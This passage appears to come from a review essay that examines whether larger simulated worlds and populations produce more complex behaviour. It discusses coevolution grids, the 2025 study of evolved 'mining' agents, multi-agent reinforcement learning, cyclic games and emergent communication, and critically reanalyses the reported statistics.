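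Less mixing does less harm. In *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning*, Williams (2004) evolved formulas to match a target function at 676 points. Each cell in a 2,500-cell grid held one formula and one test point, and formulas competed and bred only with their neighbours.

| How Williams tested each formula | Successful runs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| On the nine nearest evolving tests | 39 |
| On all 2,500 evolving tests | 26 |
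| On nine random points | 7 |
| On all 676 points | 0 |

Using only nearby tests raised the success rate from 52% to 78%. This looks like a rate effect, because two independent worlds using all the evolving tests would succeed at least once about 77% of the time. But breeding was local in both cases, so the comparison probably understates how much the grid helped.

#### How slow spread could preserve variety

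In 2006, Mitchell, Thomure and Williams proposed that coevolution works better on a grid partly because successful solutions spread slowly, which preserves diversity. In a mixed population, copies of one solution can quickly replace others that would have been useful later.

On Pagie and Mitchell's grid, whose edges wrap around, a rule can spread by only one cell in each direction per generation, so it needs at least 15 generations to reach every cell. If each rule instead competed against eight others from anywhere in the population, the best one could multiply up to ninefold per generation and take over all 900 places in four generations.

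On a grid of 300 by 300 cells, the minimum times would be 150 generations with local competition and six with mixing. Enlarging a grid therefore gives distant regions much more time to develop different solutions, while enlarging a mixed population adds hardly any time. A large world could beat the independent-trials baseline in one way if its regions developed solutions separately and later exchanged them. But neither Pagie and Mitchell nor Williams varied grid size to test this.

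Diversity may not fully explain why grids helped. *The role of speciation in spatial coevolutionary function approximation* (2007) notes that researchers did not yet fully understand the reasons. It also lists the possibility that tests on a grid can better target the weaknesses of nearby solutions.

Populations on a grid can be less diverse than mixed ones. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) simulates programs that copy themselves and need energy to survive. Programs that interacted only with neighbours became more complex than those in mixed populations but were more alike genetically, so greater genetic diversity cannot explain their complexity. In harsh conditions, only populations with local interaction survived.

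Local interaction can also help strategies that need partners. *Location, Location, Location* (Grim, Wardach and Beltrani, 2006) found that communication could emerge among simulated agents that interacted with their neighbours, under conditions where it could not emerge if everyone interacted with everyone. A few agents that understand one another can benefit if they live side by side, but in a mixed population they would rarely meet. Adding more agents to the mixed population would not help if the proportion that understood one another stayed the same.

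### Few systems vary their size

Only some of these experiments can show what population size or world size does.

| Study | Size | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| LaBar and Adami | 10 to 10,000 organisms | Population size |
| *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms* | Populations below and above 1,000 | Population size |
| Channon | Room for 100 to 6,400 agents | World size and neuron limit |
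| Pagie and Mitchell | 900 rules and 900 tests | Whether the tests evolved |
| Williams | 2,500 formulas | How the formulas were tested |

Researchers can now simulate much larger worlds on graphics processors, but most studies still do not compare sizes. In 2023, Gautier Hamon, Eleni Nisioti and Clément Moulin-Frier evolved foraging agents in a large grid world that never reset, and some populations learned to harvest food sustainably. They aimed to show that evolution could work without resets, not to find out how large the world had to be.

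JaxLife, a 2024 paper on a simulator in which agents can program machines, comes closer to addressing the question because it examines how complexity changes with computing power. But more computing power can allow more agents, more space or longer runs, so a change in complexity with computing power would not by itself show which of these matters.

The inland-foraging simulation is an exception, because Bejjani and colleagues ran the same system at several world sizes.

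## The 2025 simulation of 60,000 evolving agents

Bejjani and colleagues ran the same simulated ecology in square worlds of five sizes, from 64 to 1,024 cells wide. The behaviour they studied most closely arose even in the smallest worlds, but less often, because many small populations died out before developing it. These results support a weaker claim than the one in their abstract, where they write that some behaviours "appear only in sufficiently large environments and populations".

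The study appeared in October 2025, and a December revision added larger samples and more controls. Its simulator runs on graphics processors. In *DIRT*, Wang, Van Amburg and colleagues estimate that the simulator can hold more than 100,000 agents in one world, compared with hundreds for JaxLife. Populations passed 60,000 in the largest worlds with an all-ocean landscape.

### How the agents live

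Agents need water, energy and biomass, the material their bodies are made of. Every action uses some water and energy. The used water flows downhill to the nearest sea or lake, and new energy slowly grows on uneaten biomass. The total amount of biomass never changes, and biomass moves only when agents carry it. When an agent dies, its biomass stays in the cell where it died.

To reproduce, a parent must give its offspring a fixed amount of biomass, so it has to eat more than it needs for itself. An agent that runs short of a critical resource quickly loses health and dies, and the rest eventually die of old age.

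All agents can sense their own age, health and stores, and the resources in their cell. In some experiments, they also have a compass that shows which of four directions they are facing. In others, they can see the 7 by 7 grid of cells around them or attack one another.

Each agent's neural network has about 10,000 to 25,000 weights and no memory, and it changes only through mutation between generations. The first agents have random networks, so they start with no built-in strategy for finding food.

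The researchers started every world with one agent per 32 cells, so the smallest began with 128 agents and the largest with 32,768. They ran each set-up four times, stopping each run after two million steps or when the population died out.

### How mining begins

The main experiment simulated a beach, with sea on one side and dry land on the other. In one run, with no compasses and a world 256 cells wide, all the agents that started on land died of thirst within 5,000 steps. Those in the sea multiplied because it was full of uneaten food.

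Occasionally, an agent wandered ashore, failed to find its way back and died. Each death moved biomass from the sea to the land. By 50,000 steps, the amount on land had nearly doubled, and the population was shrinking because the sea no longer held enough for agents to breed. By 125,000 steps, almost all the biomass was on land. The last agent died at about 185,000 steps.

When agents had compasses, the population shrank in the same way at first. Some agents used their compasses to drift into the corners of the map, where they were relatively safe. At about 150,000 steps, a few began walking inland to eat and then returning to the water. By 200,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population survived to the end of the run. The researchers call this behaviour *mining*.

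A compass helps because an agent without memory cannot retrace its steps. With a compass, it can follow a fixed rule, such as walking towards the sea whenever it is short of water. Results from four other landscapes, all in worlds 512 cells wide, fit this explanation. On an island or an isthmus, walking straight east or west always leads to water, and mining arose in all eight runs with compasses. No such simple rule works around a lake or a channel, where mining arose in five of the eight runs with compasses.

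The agents themselves create the opportunity for mining by dying on land. This can happen in a world of any size, so the layout of a small beach does not rule out mining.

### Results at five sizes

The researchers counted a run as mining if the uneaten biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak. The table gives the number of runs, out of four, that met this threshold.

| World width | Mining, with compass | Died out, with compass | Mining, no compass | Died out, no compass |
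|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 cells | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 cells | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 cells | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 cells | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 cells | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Four runs per size are too few to establish a trend on their own. Mining failed to emerge in three of the 20 runs with compasses, and all three were among the eight runs at the two smallest sizes. If size made no difference, all three failures would fall among those eight runs about 5% of the time.

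All three of those populations died out within 140,000 steps. Every population with compasses on this beach either developed mining or went extinct. One population in the smallest world did both. It started mining at 70,000 steps and died out at 675,000.

When mining did arise, it started at about the same time in worlds of every size.

| World width | Start of mining in each successful run (thousands of steps) | Average fall in biomass on land |
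|---|---|---|
| 1,024 cells | 35, 40, 60, 90 | 14% |
| 512 cells | 30, 45, 50, 105 | 20% |
| 256 cells | 50, 55, 90, 145 | 45% |
| 128 cells | 20, 50, 105 | 58% |
| 64 cells | 10, 70 | 82% |

The average start in the largest worlds was about 56,000 steps, not the 34,000 printed in the revised paper.

These times overstate how quickly small worlds develop mining. A small population that would have needed 200,000 steps to develop it usually died out before then, so only the quick successes appear in the table. The 10% rule also makes large worlds look slower, because miners near the shore leave most of the land untouched. Two of the four drops that counted as mining in the largest compass worlds were exactly 15%, and another was only 11%. Mining may have begun well before it reduced the total this much.

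### A larger sample

For the revision, the researchers ran 192 more detailed comparisons of survival and mining on the beach. Half the runs had compasses. In each half, 64 worlds were 128 cells wide and 32 were 512 cells wide.

They analysed the results with a Cox model, a standard method for comparing how soon events happen in different groups. It estimates a *hazard ratio*, which compares two groups' chances of an event happening in the next moment, given that it has not happened yet. For mining, the ratio of large to small worlds was 6.07 (95% confidence interval 3.61 to 10.20), so among worlds where mining had not yet begun, large ones were about six times as likely as small ones to begin it at any given time. For extinction, the ratio was 0.04, so large worlds died out at about one twenty-fifth the rate of small ones.

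The researchers write in one sentence of the revised text that mining happens sooner in smaller worlds. This is evidently a slip, because their next sentence and the model's results both indicate the opposite.

Having a compass mattered even more than the size of the world. It multiplied the rate of mining by about 35 and cut the extinction rate to 3% of what it was without one.

The totals also give a rough idea of how often small worlds succeeded. Mining arose in 68 of the 192 runs. If it arose in all 32 large worlds with compasses, as it had in the first four, then it arose in at most 36 of the 64 small worlds with compasses, or 56%. There were 135 extinctions, at most 96 of them in worlds without compasses. If no large world with compasses died out, at least 39 of the 64 small worlds with compasses did.

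### Separating numbers, food and space

The number of agents, the amount of space and the total food rise together in these experiments. The researchers tried to separate these factors in further runs, using agents with compasses on a beach 256 cells wide.

The starting population had no clear effect on mining or extinction, because population sizes converged within 50,000 steps. Starting with 8,192 agents instead of 128 raised the average peak by only 27%, from 3,178 to 4,026. The control rules out the starting number as the cause, but it provides little evidence about the effect of population size later in the run, because those sizes hardly differed.

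Changing the food supply did change the population. Normally, a quarter of the cells contain biomass at the start.

| Share of cells with biomass at the start | Average peak population |
|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1,608 |
| 1/8 | 2,466 |
| 1/4 | 3,786 |
| 1/2 | 5,353 |

Mining arose more consistently and extinction became rarer as the food supply increased. This suggests that more agents can help even in the same amount of space, but more food also makes it easier to stay alive. Capping the population while leaving the food supply unchanged would better test whether the number of agents matters.

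Scale did not help when mutations were too small or too large. Mutation normally changed each weight by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.03. At a tenth of that, offspring differed too little from their parents for new behaviour to develop, and populations died out. At ten times the usual value, populations also died out, presumably because offspring rarely inherited a working policy. Mining arose in at least three of four runs at every standard deviation tested between 0.006 and about 0.08.

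#### Networks that failed in smaller worlds

The strongest sign that size changes what can evolve comes from a test that replaced the usual network, which has two layers of 64 units, with either a much simpler one or a more complex one. In worlds 256 cells wide, all four populations with the simpler network died out, as did half of those with the more complex one. Populations with either network consistently developed mining in worlds 512 cells wide.

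The researchers suggest that a small network can represent fewer good policies, and that a large one has more possible policies to search through. A larger world could help with both problems by supporting more agents. They also suggest that successful mutants spread more slowly across a larger world, which preserves variety, as in coevolution on grids.

The experiment did not test the second idea. Researchers could test it by regularly moving agents to random places in the sea, which would keep their number the same but let successful lineages spread everywhere at once. If mining then became rarer, slow spread would be a likely reason for the success of large worlds.

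### Is a large world more than many small ones?

A world 512 cells wide has the same area as 16 worlds 128 cells wide. The researchers wanted to know whether it simply behaves like those 16 worlds added together, so they compared three sets of runs:

- 4 worlds 512 cells wide, with 8,192 starting agents each
- 16 worlds 256 cells wide, with 2,048 each
- 64 worlds 128 cells wide, with 512 each

Each set had the same total area and the same total number of starting agents. The researchers reasoned that if large worlds were equivalent to many small ones, mining should arise in about the same proportion of runs in every set. With compasses, mining arose in all four of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 middle-sized ones, but it did not arise reliably in the smallest. They concluded that the advantage of large worlds could not be explained as the effect of running more small simulations.

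Their expectation was wrong, because under the independent-trials baseline the chance of success rises with the number of small worlds combined.

| Chance in one small world | Chance in at least one of 4 | Chance in at least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 81% |
| 20% | 59% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

If about half of the small worlds produce mining, which fits the totals from the larger sample, the baseline predicts that 94% of worlds four times as large will produce it too. Mining emerged in 15 of the 16 worlds of that size, also 94%. For worlds 16 times as large, the baseline predicts mining nearly every time, and it emerged in all four.

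One would also expect this result if a large world behaved like the average of 16 small ones. Suppose half of the small worlds developed mining at about the same time and lost 58% of the biomass on land, the average for that size. Across all 16, the loss would be about 29%, well above the 10% needed to count as mining.

#### Six times as fast, not sixteen

The large world also showed no extra advantage in speed of discovery, and relative to its area it appears to have developed mining more slowly than the small worlds. Sixteen independent small worlds would together produce their first success at 16 times the rate of one. The large world's measured rate was about six times that of a small world, and the top of the confidence interval was only 10.2.

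But the 10% rule could explain much of this shortfall. If one of the 16 small worlds lost 58% of the biomass on its land, the total across all of them would fall by less than 4%, so it would take about three such worlds to reach 10%. If mining is equally likely to start at any time, the third success among 16 worlds takes on average a fifth as long as the first success in a single world. The expected ratio is then closer to five than to 16, so the measured ratio of six is no longer surprisingly low. This is a rough estimate, because in an undivided world the first miners can also spread along the shore.

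Making the map four times as wide gives it 16 times the area but only four times as much shoreline. If new miners mostly come from agents living near the shore, a large world would have about four times as many chances to produce them as a small one. More of the large world's food is also far inland, where agents can reach it only by making longer trips.

Extinction also affects the baseline, because some of the 16 separate worlds would soon die out and could then no longer develop mining. The combined rate of developing mining would therefore start at 16 times the rate of one world and fall as worlds died out.

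Because of these complications, the ratio of six does not prove that large worlds are worse at producing mining for their size, and there is no evidence that they are better. The comparison is not very informative because the usual agents with compasses succeed so often that at least one of 16 small worlds would almost certainly produce mining. A better test would use agents that rarely succeed in a small world.

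The simple networks come closest to such a test. Suppose that none of the four worlds 256 cells wide succeeded and all four worlds 512 cells wide did. Under the independent-trials baseline, these results are most likely if each smaller world has a 33% chance of success, and even then their probability is only about 8%. This hints at a real advantage of undivided space, but the researchers tried several networks and ran each only four times.

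### Large worlds do survive longer

The runs without compasses are much better evidence that space matters in itself. Hardly any agents in them developed mining on the beach, so these runs show how long a population could last without it.

| World width | When each population died out (thousands of steps) |
|---|---|
| 64 cells | 25, 40, 40, 45 |
| 128 cells | 55, 55, 65, 90 |
| 256 cells | 110, 125, 165, 185 |
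| 512 cells | 280, 945, 1,070, 1,085 |
| 1,024 cells | None had died out by 2,000 |

In worlds 128 cells wide, populations lasted about 66,000 steps on average. Sixteen of these worlds cover the same area as one world 512 cells wide. If each population faced the same risk of extinction at every step, the last of the 16 would die out after about 224,000 steps. It would probably die sooner, because the four recorded times are close together. All four populations in the worlds 512 cells wide lasted longer than 224,000 steps, and three lasted more than four times as long. A large world therefore kept its population alive for longer than the same area divided into small worlds would have.

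*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) reports that Aaron Walsman, who led the study, thinks large worlds are stable because their large populations give them time to recover from early misfortunes.

The shape of the world is probably just as important. These populations die out mainly because biomass leaks across the shore from the sea to the land. Sixteen small beaches have four times as much shoreline as one large beach with the same total area. Agents far out at sea also take longer to wander ashore. If they move at random, covering four times the distance takes about 16 times as long. The leak resembles the loss of animals from the edges of a small patch of habitat.

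Larger worlds therefore have more agents and more time in which to develop mining. A world 512 cells wide can hold about 16 times as many agents as one 128 cells wide, and without mining its population lasted about 13 times as long. Together, these differences give roughly 200 times as many opportunities to develop mining before extinction. The figure is approximate because populations shrink over time and not all agents live near the shore, but it helps explain why mining developed so much more reliably in the larger worlds.

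It also suggests a way to change the result without changing the size of the world. If the researchers occasionally returned some biomass from the land to the sea, small populations would have longer to develop mining and might succeed nearly as reliably as large ones. If the rewards for going inland stayed about the same and mining still did not appear, extinction would no longer be enough to explain its absence.

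### Hunting with and without sight

The researchers studied hunting separately, in all-ocean worlds between 128 and 1,024 cells wide. All the agents could attack and had compasses, but only some could see. An attack killed every agent in the 3 by 3 block of cells directly in front of the attacker, which could then eat what the victims had been carrying.

| World width | Agents per 100 cells, sighted | Agents per 100 cells, blind | Kills per 100 attacks, sighted | Kills per 100 attacks, blind |
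|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 cells | 6.0 | 2.2 | 73 | 24 |
| 512 cells | 6.2 | 2.8 | 75 | 38 |
| 256 cells | 6.4 | 3.8 | 76 | 69 |
| 128 cells | 6.7 | 5.2 | 78 | 85 |

Sighted agents attacked rarely, on 1% to 2% of their turns. They made 73 to 78 kills per 100 attacks at every world size, with the highest average in the smallest world. They therefore did not need a large world to hunt well, at least within the range tested.

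Vision made a bigger difference in large worlds because blind agents did worse there. Bejjani and colleagues found that blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where even a badly aimed attack could hit another agent. One attack could also kill several agents at once. The blind agents' 85 kills per 100 attacks in the smallest world therefore don't show that they had become better hunters.

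Clustering could also explain why blind populations were so sparse in large worlds. The researchers note in the revised paper that blind agents tended to gather in the corners of the map and explored little of the ocean. A world 1,024 cells wide has 64 times the area of one 128 cells wide but only four corners, so agents that stay there miss a larger share of the food.

The agents' field of view mattered more than how much room they had. In worlds 512 cells wide, agents that could see only 3 by 3 cells behaved much like blind ones. Enlarging the field of view from 7 by 7 to 9 by 9 made little difference. When each attack did half as much damage, agents attacked less often and killed less efficiently, and their populations grew larger.

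Large worlds gave more consistent results partly because they average over more agents. The average population of sighted agents varied between runs by about 3% in worlds 128 cells wide and 1% in worlds 512 cells wide. Random differences normally shrink with the square root of the number of agents, so 16 times as many agents should reduce the variation about fourfold, close to the roughly threefold reduction observed. The largest worlds did not continue the pattern, because one of their four populations was about 10% smaller than the others.

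### Did any behaviour appear only in large worlds?

Among agents with compasses, mining arose in two of the four smallest worlds, which started with 128 agents, so it did not require a large population. The data fit an explanation in which small populations produce fewer new policies, and those below some size often die out before a new policy works.

Without compasses, mining arose on the beach in one of the four largest worlds in the main experiment and in none of the smaller ones. The effect in that one world was weak, with biomass on land falling by 12.4%. Mining on the beach also arose in one of the four worlds 256 cells wide that started with 8,192 agents, so it did not require the largest size. On the island, mining arose in three of four worlds 512 cells wide.

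A few failures in small worlds also can't establish a hard limit. In the comparison of equal total areas, none of the 64 small beaches without compasses produced mining. Together, they cover the same area as one of the largest beaches, and only one in four of the largest beaches produced mining. If that much area has a 25% chance of producing mining, all 64 small beaches would fail 75% of the time, even if dividing the space made no difference.

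Mining by agents with the simple networks remains the best candidate for a strategy that needs a larger world. Running these networks 50 or 100 times at each size would show whether their chance of mining in small worlds is zero or just low. A quicker experiment would be to move successful miners with these networks from a large world into small ones, to see whether the policy is hard to find there or the miners struggle to survive.

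The answer also depends on what counts as mining. The researchers measured the percentage of biomass that agents removed from the land, which can be high in a world of any size. If they had required agents to go a minimum distance inland, mining would have been impossible in worlds below a certain size, but they could have worked out that size from the map without running the simulation.

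## Reinforcement learning with many agents

In the evolution experiments, a larger population also held more variants for selection to act on. In reinforcement learning, adding agents often doesn't add variants, because agents that share one policy are all copies of a single learner.

When agents are copies that share one network, adding more of them gives the network more experience to learn from at each time step. Each copy also faces more rivals and possible partners, which can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

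### Two million copies of one predator

In *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017), all the simulated predators shared one policy, a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The network received each predator's view of its surroundings along with that predator's identity code, a list of five numbers. Two predators in the same situation could therefore act differently.

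The researchers began with 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. The two populations rose and fell in regular cycles, with the predators a quarter of a cycle behind the prey, as in the Lotka–Volterra equations biologists use for real predators and prey. These cycles depended on continued learning. When the researchers made the prey breed faster, predators that kept learning adjusted, but with learning switched off, the prey filled the map and the predators starved because they could hardly form groups to hunt.

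To study group hunting, the researchers kept the number of predators fixed by making them immortal, and alternated two kinds of prey, "sheep" that only a group could catch and "rabbits" that a predator could catch alone. They ran the experiment once with 10,000 predators and once with 2 million on a map 100 times larger. In both runs, the share of predators in groups fell almost to zero when rabbits arrived and rose sharply when sheep did.

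Having 200 times as many predators therefore made little visible difference. Density only doubled, and each predator still saw only its own neighbourhood. But the smaller world was already large, so the comparison cannot show whether ten or a hundred predators would have behaved the same way. Joining a group was also one of nine actions the researchers had given the predators, so the predators only had to learn when to use it.

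### More agents or more policies

Neural MMO, the simulated role-playing world from 2019, gives clearer evidence because Suarez and colleagues varied the number of agents and the number of policies separately. Agents enter at the edges of the map with enough food and water for 32 time steps. Water never runs out, but a forest tile feeds only one agent and then has a 2.5% chance of regrowing at each step. A lone agent survives easily, while a crowd soon uses up the nearest food.

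On a fixed map, agents explored more widely when there were more of them. They received no reward for exploring itself, but those that walked past the exhausted tiles lived longer, so training reinforced exploration. This effect can occur even when all agents share a single policy, because moving away from crowded ground helps each of them.

Adding policies had a different effect. A single population tended to make one deep path into the map, while eight separately trained populations made many shallower paths in different regions. Copies of one policy cannot outcompete each other, since any improvement reaches all of them. But a policy that shares the map with other policies can gain by going where they do not. For example, if it visits the north more often, it gets more practice at living there. To spread out in the same way, a single policy would have to store the skills for every region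 and a rule for which copy goes where.

Suarez and colleagues found that populations separate "given a sufficiently large and resource-rich environment". The size needed can be estimated roughly from the game's rules. An agent uses one unit of food per step, and a forest tile supplies five units and then takes 40 steps on average to regrow. Each agent therefore needs at least eight forest tiles, and a population of 16 needs 128. A region with 60 forest tiles could not support that population, however well it specialised. Eight such populations would need 1,024 forest tiles, about a sixth of an 80 by 80 map.

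The number of regional niches therefore depends partly on world size, but the researchers did not test this, because they used one fixed map for the comparison. In *Neural MMO v1.3*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2020) generated a map twice as large for a later version of the platform, with more food farther from the centre. This map would suit such a test, but they trained their agents on the smaller one.

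Both effects also depended on other features of the world. When agents trained on many random maps instead of one, populations of every size explored well, and the advantage of larger ones was harder to see. The regional pattern became less clear when agents could fight, because some then had a reason to seek each other out.

The researchers also held tournaments that placed agents from different training conditions in one world. Agents from larger training populations always survived longer. The training conditions differed in both the number of agents and the number of policies, from 16 agents with one policy to 128 agents with eight. The maximum number of agents also varied at random between training worlds, so agents from the larger conditions had practised in both sparse and crowded worlds. Whatever the cause, policies from small populations did badly against stronger competitors, even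 when the world held about as many agents as they had trained with.

### How crowding can reveal a better strategy

*Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) uses crowding deliberately. In its game, young clams swim until they choose to settle, after which they cannot move again. A settled clam grows a shell and earns reward by filtering food from the water. A few patches offer much more food, but they are more than ten steps from the start, and a clam can see only seven cells in each direction.

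When a clam learns alone, training makes it settle earlier and earlier, because each step of delay reduces its reward unless the clam reaches a patch. A clam that settles on the first of 250 steps can feed for 249 steps, while one that waits until step 11 can feed for only 239.

In a group, shells that touch another clam's shell collect no food, so clams that swim away from the crowd do better, and some reach the rich patches. The same learning rule that trapped the lone clam pushes these clams outwards.

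Malthusian reinforcement learning runs many copies of the game, called islands, and changes how many agents are on each. It moves more members of a population to islands where that population has earned more, but keeps the total number of agents across all islands fixed. A successful strategy attracts more agents, which reduces its rewards and forces the agents to look for a better one. The method is named after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that prosperity makes populations grow.

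Agents trained in this way found the rich patches, and the best islands usually ended up with about 32 clams. Groups trained at a fixed size of 32 also found the patches, but less consistently, and they could later forget them. Learners trained in 32 separate solitary worlds never stopped settling immediately. With a standard curiosity bonus, they found a patch only occasionally.

Comparing 32 clams together with 32 apart is close to comparing a population with independent trials. In both cases, 32 agents supplied experience to one network, but only those that competed for space reliably found the better strategy, so the number of attempts alone does not explain the result. The solitary clams shared a policy, whereas fully independent trials would use 32 separate learners. Those learners would probably have failed too, since each would have had the same incentive to settle early.

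Leibo and colleagues measured success by placing trained clams alone in a world, where the clams still swam to the rich patches. The strategy was therefore useful to a lone clam, but at least with this learning rule, clams needed a crowd to discover it, so a developer who trained only a lone clam would have missed it.

#### Four policies and the same number of agents

A second game tested the value of having several policies. Agents ate two types of shrub that suppressed each other's growth. An agent earned more for eating the same type repeatedly, and its reward dropped when it switched. Specialists in the two types also helped each other, because each removed the shrubs that held back the other's food.

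The researchers compared one policy shared by 960 agents with four policies shared by 240 agents each. The four-policy populations earned more, both in total and per agent, although each network received only a quarter as much experience. A single network had to learn both diets and how to choose between them, whereas separate networks could start with slight preferences and diverge. Because the number of agents was the same, this comparison is better evidence for the effect of extra policies than the Neural MMO tournaments are.

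### When strategies beat one another in a loop

In competitive games, the number of policies can determine whether training makes progress. If strategies beat one another in a loop, an agent that trains only against its latest opponent can keep changing without improving. *JiangJun* (2023) found such a loop in xiangqi (Chinese chess) among successive agents from a single training run.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) calculates how many strategies an agent should train against to avoid this. Its "population" is the set of stored opponents, which don't have to be in the same world together, so a two-player game can have a training population of hundreds.

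#### A worked example

Suppose beginners play rock, paper or scissors, and an expert strategy beats all three but is harder to find. At each stage, the learner looks for the easiest strategy that beats every opponent in its training population. It then adds that strategy to the population and drops the oldest one.

With only one stored opponent, the learner answers rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. It can repeat this cycle forever without finding the expert strategy. With two stored opponents, say rock and paper, no beginner's strategy beats both. Rock loses to paper, paper only draws with paper, and scissors loses to rock, so the learner has to find the expert strategy.

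A richer game needs a larger training population. In the five-move version of the game, which adds lizard and Spock, every move beats two others. Two stored opponents are no longer enough:

| Stored opponents | Move that beats both |
|---|---|
| Rock and Spock | Paper |
| Spock and paper | Lizard |
| Paper and lizard | Scissors |
| Lizard and scissors | Rock |
| Scissors and rock | Spock |

After the last row, the learner drops scissors and returns to the first row. With three different stored opponents, it cannot continue this cycle because no move beats three others, so again only an expert strategy will work.

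#### The general result

Czarnecki and colleagues consider games whose strategies fall into levels. Any strategy on a higher level beats every strategy on a lower one, so loops occur only within a level. They prove that the learner will keep moving up the levels if it stores at least as many opponents as there are strategies on the largest level. Fewer can be enough, as the example shows.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" argues that real games have few strategies at the lowest levels of skill, a great many in the middle and few again at the top. A learner that starts above the level with the most strategies needs to store only as many opponents as there are strategies at the level of its strongest opponent. Imitating good players before training can therefore reduce the number of opponents a learner needs.

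Games can have a huge number of strategies at intermediate skill levels that beat one another in loops. "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a loop of at least 2^1000 strategies. The proof imagines players who use their early moves as a code to tell each other which strategy they are following. Each player then deliberately wins or loses according to a table, which the designer can fill in to create any loop. Nobody would normally play like this, but the loop is so large that no training population could cover every loop in Go.

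To test the theory, the researchers collected up to about 1,000 strategies for each of several games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and Go on tiny boards. They started with a population of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through the same strategies. Larger ones reached better strategies before getting stuck, and above a critical size, almost all reached the best. No population was large enough in an artificial game made entirely of loops, while a single opponent was enough in a game with a strict ranking.

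With that learning rule, running for longer does not help below the critical size. This size refers to the number of stored strategies, regardless of how many agents are alive at once or how much space they share. Yang and colleagues' two million predators shared one policy, so their population size by this measure was one. Developers can save old versions of an agent to increase this number without enlarging the world. Leibo and colleagues note that the developers of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, trained new versions to defeat all the earlier ones.

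The critical size is hard to predict for a new game. Czarnecki and colleagues say they cannot easily measure the widest level without working through every possible course of play. They can group sampled strategies into clusters instead, but *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found that the population needed for real chess strategies did not always match the largest cluster.

### Tool use with six agents or fewer

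Sophisticated behaviour can emerge in a small population. In the hide-and-seek game of Baker and colleagues, agents learned to use boxes and ramps and went through six stages of strategy, with at most three hiders and three seekers. In the last stage, the hiders countered the seekers' box-riding by locking all the boxes before building a shelter.

Each new strategy created a problem for the other team, so a few agents could keep producing new tasks for one another. The agents normally shared one policy, but agents with separate policies also reached all six stages, although they needed more experience. When the rooms and objects varied less, fewer stages emerged, and hiders sometimes settled for simpler strategies such as running away.

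In the experiment, tool use of this kind emerged in teams of three or fewer agents, so it does not require a large population. The researchers never tried larger teams, so extra agents might still have added something.

### Cooperation on larger grids

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) varied the number of agents and found little effect. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma with their four nearest neighbours on a square grid. Two cooperators earned 1 point each, and two defectors earned nothing. When a defector met a cooperator in the size comparison, the defector earned 1.25 points and the cooperator lost 0.25.

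All the agents shared one network, which chose between cooperating and defecting. The researchers controlled how much the agents explored, meaning how often they tried an action that did not look best. Cooperation stayed fairly high with little exploration during training but collapsed as exploration increased, even though training remained stable.

The pattern was nearly the same on grids of 30 by 30, 40 by 40 and 50 by 50 cells, which held 900, 1,600 and 2,500 agents. The largest difference was that agents cooperated slightly less on larger grids when exploration was low.

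This result is unsurprising given the design. An agent on the largest grid still had four neighbours, and its network received only their last moves and its own. That gives 32 possible inputs at any grid size, so a larger grid could only change how often each one occurred. The number of agents also rose less than threefold, so it remains unclear what would happen with ten agents or a million.

Changing the connections between agents had a much larger effect than changing their number. When Weng and Lee added some long-distance links but kept 900 agents with an average of four neighbours each, cooperation stayed low at every level of exploration. In the experiments with bacteria, population size also mattered less than which individuals met.

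The researchers also divided the agents into ten groups of 90, each with its own network, and concluded that less sharing protects cooperation. The evidence for this is weaker because the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with. The researchers had to set the threshold for collapse at 15% cooperation for these agents, compared with 55% for the fully shared network. The lower initial cooperation partly explains why the grouped agents were less sensitive to exploration.

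### Learning a common vocabulary

Researchers have also tested whether larger groups of learning agents develop better languages. In a typical experiment, a speaker sees several objects and sends a symbol, which has no meaning at first, to indicate one of them. A listener then has to choose the right object. One might expect larger communities to develop more regular languages, because their members have to be understood by more people. Linguists also regard community size as an important influence on human languages.

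*On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) describes a 2019 study of neural network agents in which population size was unrelated to how quickly the agents developed a language or how well they understood one another. The 2022 paper suggests this was because the agents were too alike. If some agents learn faster than others, as some people do, the mix of learners could affect which language develops. The paper's experiments only partly supported this explanation.

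Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues tested populations of up to 100 agents in 2022. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) cites their work as evidence that the languages agents develop often do not become more structured in larger populations unless researchers add another pressure, such as imitation or differences between agents. Each agent in the 2022 study could only speak or only listen, which may have hidden an effect of size, because a speaker that never listens has no need to use the same words as other speakers.

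More recently, *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* tested agents that each had their own network and learned partly by imitating the speakers they heard. It compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents that named objects in photographs, with ten runs at each size.

| Agents | Average interactions with each possible partner | Listener chose correctly | Two agents used the same word |
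|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,100 | 99.0% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 1,010 | 97.4% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 95.9% | 92.0% |

A hundredfold increase in population hardly changed how often agents agreed on a word. Listeners were slightly less accurate in larger populations, but the researchers observed that accuracy seemed to be heading for the same level at all three sizes, though more slowly in the larger ones. The difference in accuracy therefore probably reflects how fast listeners learned.

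The agents' roles mattered far more than their number. In a separate test with ten agents, half could only speak and half could only listen. Two speakers used the same word for the same object less than 2% of the time, but listeners still chose correctly 98% of the time because they had learned each speaker's vocabulary. When every agent could both speak and listen, agreement between speakers rose to 54%, and imitation raised it to 94%.

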